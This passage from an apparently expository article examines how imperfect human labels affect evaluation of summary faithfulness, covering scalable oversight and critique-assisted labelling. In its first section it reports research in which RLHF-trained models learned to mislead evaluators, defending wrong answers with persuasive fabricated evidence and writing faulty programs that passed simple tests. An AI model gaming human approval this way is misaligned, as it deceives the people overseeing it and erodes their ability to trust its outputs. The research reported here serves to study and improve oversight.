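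### Does feedback reward convincing errors?

Real training can go further than selection, since a model learns to produce more of whatever scores well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes wrong outputs harder to recognise. Small language models either answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, or wrote short programs. Freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. Students had ten minutes to judge each program.

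| | Answers, reward model for this task | Answers, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more persuasive fabricated evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, wrong outputs misled people much less often.

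Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the question-answering experiments. The reward models scored answers without seeing the passage. The model being trained saw so little of the passage that GPT-4o estimated 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. A model can't learn to answer correctly under those conditions, but it can still learn to sound convincing. With full passages, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

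Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but seem right to object that these experiments show little about how often ordinary training has this effect. The original results are still informative about a narrower case, in which the reward comes from a judge who can't see the evidence. Overseers of long summaries can be in a similar position, because an annotator who never finds the contradicting passage also has to go by how plausible the summary sounds.

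### Testing a checker that may be better than people

Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful and that annotators with a recall of 0.58 have labelled 174 of them as unfaithful. Checker A finds 270 of the 300, including 160 of those 174. Checker B finds 150, all among the 174. Neither checker flags a faithful summary.

| | Unfaithful summaries found | Measured recall | Measured precision | F1 |
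|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 270 of 300 | 92% | 59% | 0.72 |
| Checker B | 150 of 300 | 86% | 100% | 0.93 |

Checker B scores much higher even though it misses half of the unfaithful summaries. Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked DeFacto partly because scoring against its incomplete labels would penalise a model for finding real errors. A developer who chose checker B and then trained a summariser on its verdicts would also pass the annotators' blind spots on to the summariser.

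If the checker is meant to help people, it should be judged by whether they find more real errors with it than without it, and their unaided labels don't measure this. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by planting flaws. They were studying *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided.

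Saunders and colleagues used questions that asked for a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. For each question, they collected a summary by a language model, an honest one by a person, and one in which the same person deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect. Other labellers, who had not seen the text before, listed every fault they could find. For each kind of summary, one labeller worked alone and another also saw up to eight critiques by the same language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Labellers had no time limit.

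| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of labellers' criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries in which labellers found a fault | 54% | 78% |

The first three rows cover the deliberately misleading summaries, whose writers also judged whether the criticisms were valid. The first row is the best evidence that the help worked, because the answers were known in advance. Given the reported standard errors, the 18-point gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 32 points.

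Labellers were told to take enough time to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time, but even with help they missed more than half of the planted flaws. Invalid criticisms also rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because labellers made more criticisms and about the same share were wrong.

The result is weaker for faithfulness than the totals suggest. Most of the model's critiques pointed out omissions, which are not factual errors, and criticisms of inaccuracies increased only modestly. Every misleading summary contained a planted flaw, so these summaries can't show how often the critiques led labellers to fault a flawless one. The model had to offer critiques even when it had nothing to criticise, and some of the rise from 54% to 78% may be false alarms like those GPT-4's suggestions caused in StorySumm.

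Saunders and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Labellers judged under 15% of the weakest models' summaries to be free of faults, compared with over 30% of the best models'. The better models may have made fewer errors, or subtler ones. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries. But the gap between recognising a poor summary and explaining what was wrong with it showed no clear sign of shrinking as models grew, so an assistant may detect an error that it can't point out to a person.

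Later work has used stronger models in the same role, but with less decisive tests. Unlike the 2022 study, none of these later studies had both known answers and a comparison group that worked without suggestions. In Peisakhovsky and colleagues' 2025 recheck of DeFacto, GPT-4o's suggestions helped raise the number of recorded errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. The recheck had no comparison group, so some of the increase may come from looking at the summaries a second time. Schroeder and colleagues' 2025 experiment on labelling themes had a comparison group but no known answers.

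### What each remedy leaves uncovered

| Remedy | What it adds | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Recall measured against known answers | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Flags with checkable evidence | A way for others to verify each flag | Errors that nobody flagged |
| Several protocols | Errors that one group or format misses | Errors that they all miss |
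| Estimated recall | A corrected error rate | Changes in the errors since the estimate |
| Reported uncertainty | A range instead of a single figure | Mistakes shared by all the labels behind it |

Planted errors are the most direct test of oversight, but they have to resemble real ones. If annotators catch 90% of planted errors but only 58% of real ones, correcting a flagged rate of 17.4% with the planted figure gives an estimated error rate of 19.3% when the true rate is 30%. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. It separated flawed from sound programs almost perfectly when the model had been deliberately trained to write flawed ones, but it was hardly better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF model. Flaws written to mislead, like those of Saunders and colleagues, are probably a better test than negated sentences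 and swapped names, though the subtle errors people write may differ from those models make.

Asking annotators for evidence with each flag makes their labels easier to correct. One article in DeFacto reported that 89 of 157 school closures between 2006 and 2016 were in mainly rural areas of Wales, and the summary said "almost half" over "the past decade". The annotator objected to both phrases. The first objection is right, since 89 is more than half of 157, but the second is wrong. This mistake would not have been visible if the annotator had only marked the summary "unfaithful". But the explanations have to be specific, and in a sample of 400, only a quarter were usable without changes. Evidence from a model also needs checking. In the study by Wen and colleagues, one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics that the model had made up.

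Subbiah and colleagues recommend using several groups of annotators and several protocols. This finds more errors, as it did in StorySumm, but it also adds false alarms, as happens when one annotator's flag is enough to count something as an error.

If an estimate of a program's recall will be used to correct its verdicts, the estimate has to come from similar material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, a program judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs in a test set, and the researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The test set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, and the researchers acknowledge that applying the rates to such pairs is plausible but untested.

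Fiedler asks researchers to report whether they corrected a score, how they measured the judge's error rates, and which sources of random variation their intervals reflect. If the judge is poor, they should make a weaker claim rather than choose the method with the most favourable result. These practices would prevent much overconfidence, but they would not have been enough in the biology comparison if Fiedler had reported only the shared correction, because its interval excluded the true value. An interval based on labels from people who all overlook invented motives would also exclude the true value, and nobody could detect the error without better labels.

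### When imperfect labels are good enough

Many decisions don't require an accurate error rate. If annotators catch 58% of errors in every summariser's output and raise no false alarms, a summariser with a 30% error rate is flagged 17.4% of the time and one with a 20% error rate 11.6% of the time, so the better one still ranks higher. The split-half results for crowdworkers showed that even poor labels can rank summarisers consistently.

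The ranking can also stay correct when recall differs somewhat between the summarisers. Without false alarms, a summariser with twice as many errors will look worse unless annotators are less than half as likely to catch them. When the error rates are closer, a modest difference in recall is enough to reverse the order. If annotators catch 40% of the errors in the first summariser's output and 70% in the second's, they flag 12% and 14%, so the worse one looks better. Fiedler found something similar on mathematics questions, where his two models were 0.3 points apart. The slightly better model was 4.6 points behind in the judge's raw verdicts, with an interval that excluded a tie. Imperfect labels are therefore better suited to detecting a large difference in faithfulness between summarisers than to choosing between two successive versions of the same model.

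Human labels are also fairly dependable for obvious errors. When all three freelancers in StorySumm had flagged the same sentence, its authors flagged 13 of the 14 summaries, as did the group given GPT-4's suggestions. When one of the three freelancers had passed the sentence, the authors flagged 11 of 21 summaries and the assisted group flagged 16. A developer whose summariser makes many obvious errors can use such labels to remove most of them, as in the selection example, where the true error rate fell by more than half.

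However, the number of people who notice an error depends on how visible it is, not on the harm it could do. For example, the invented reason for raising a patient's diabetes medication was hard to spot, but a doctor who believed it could make a wrong decision about treatment.
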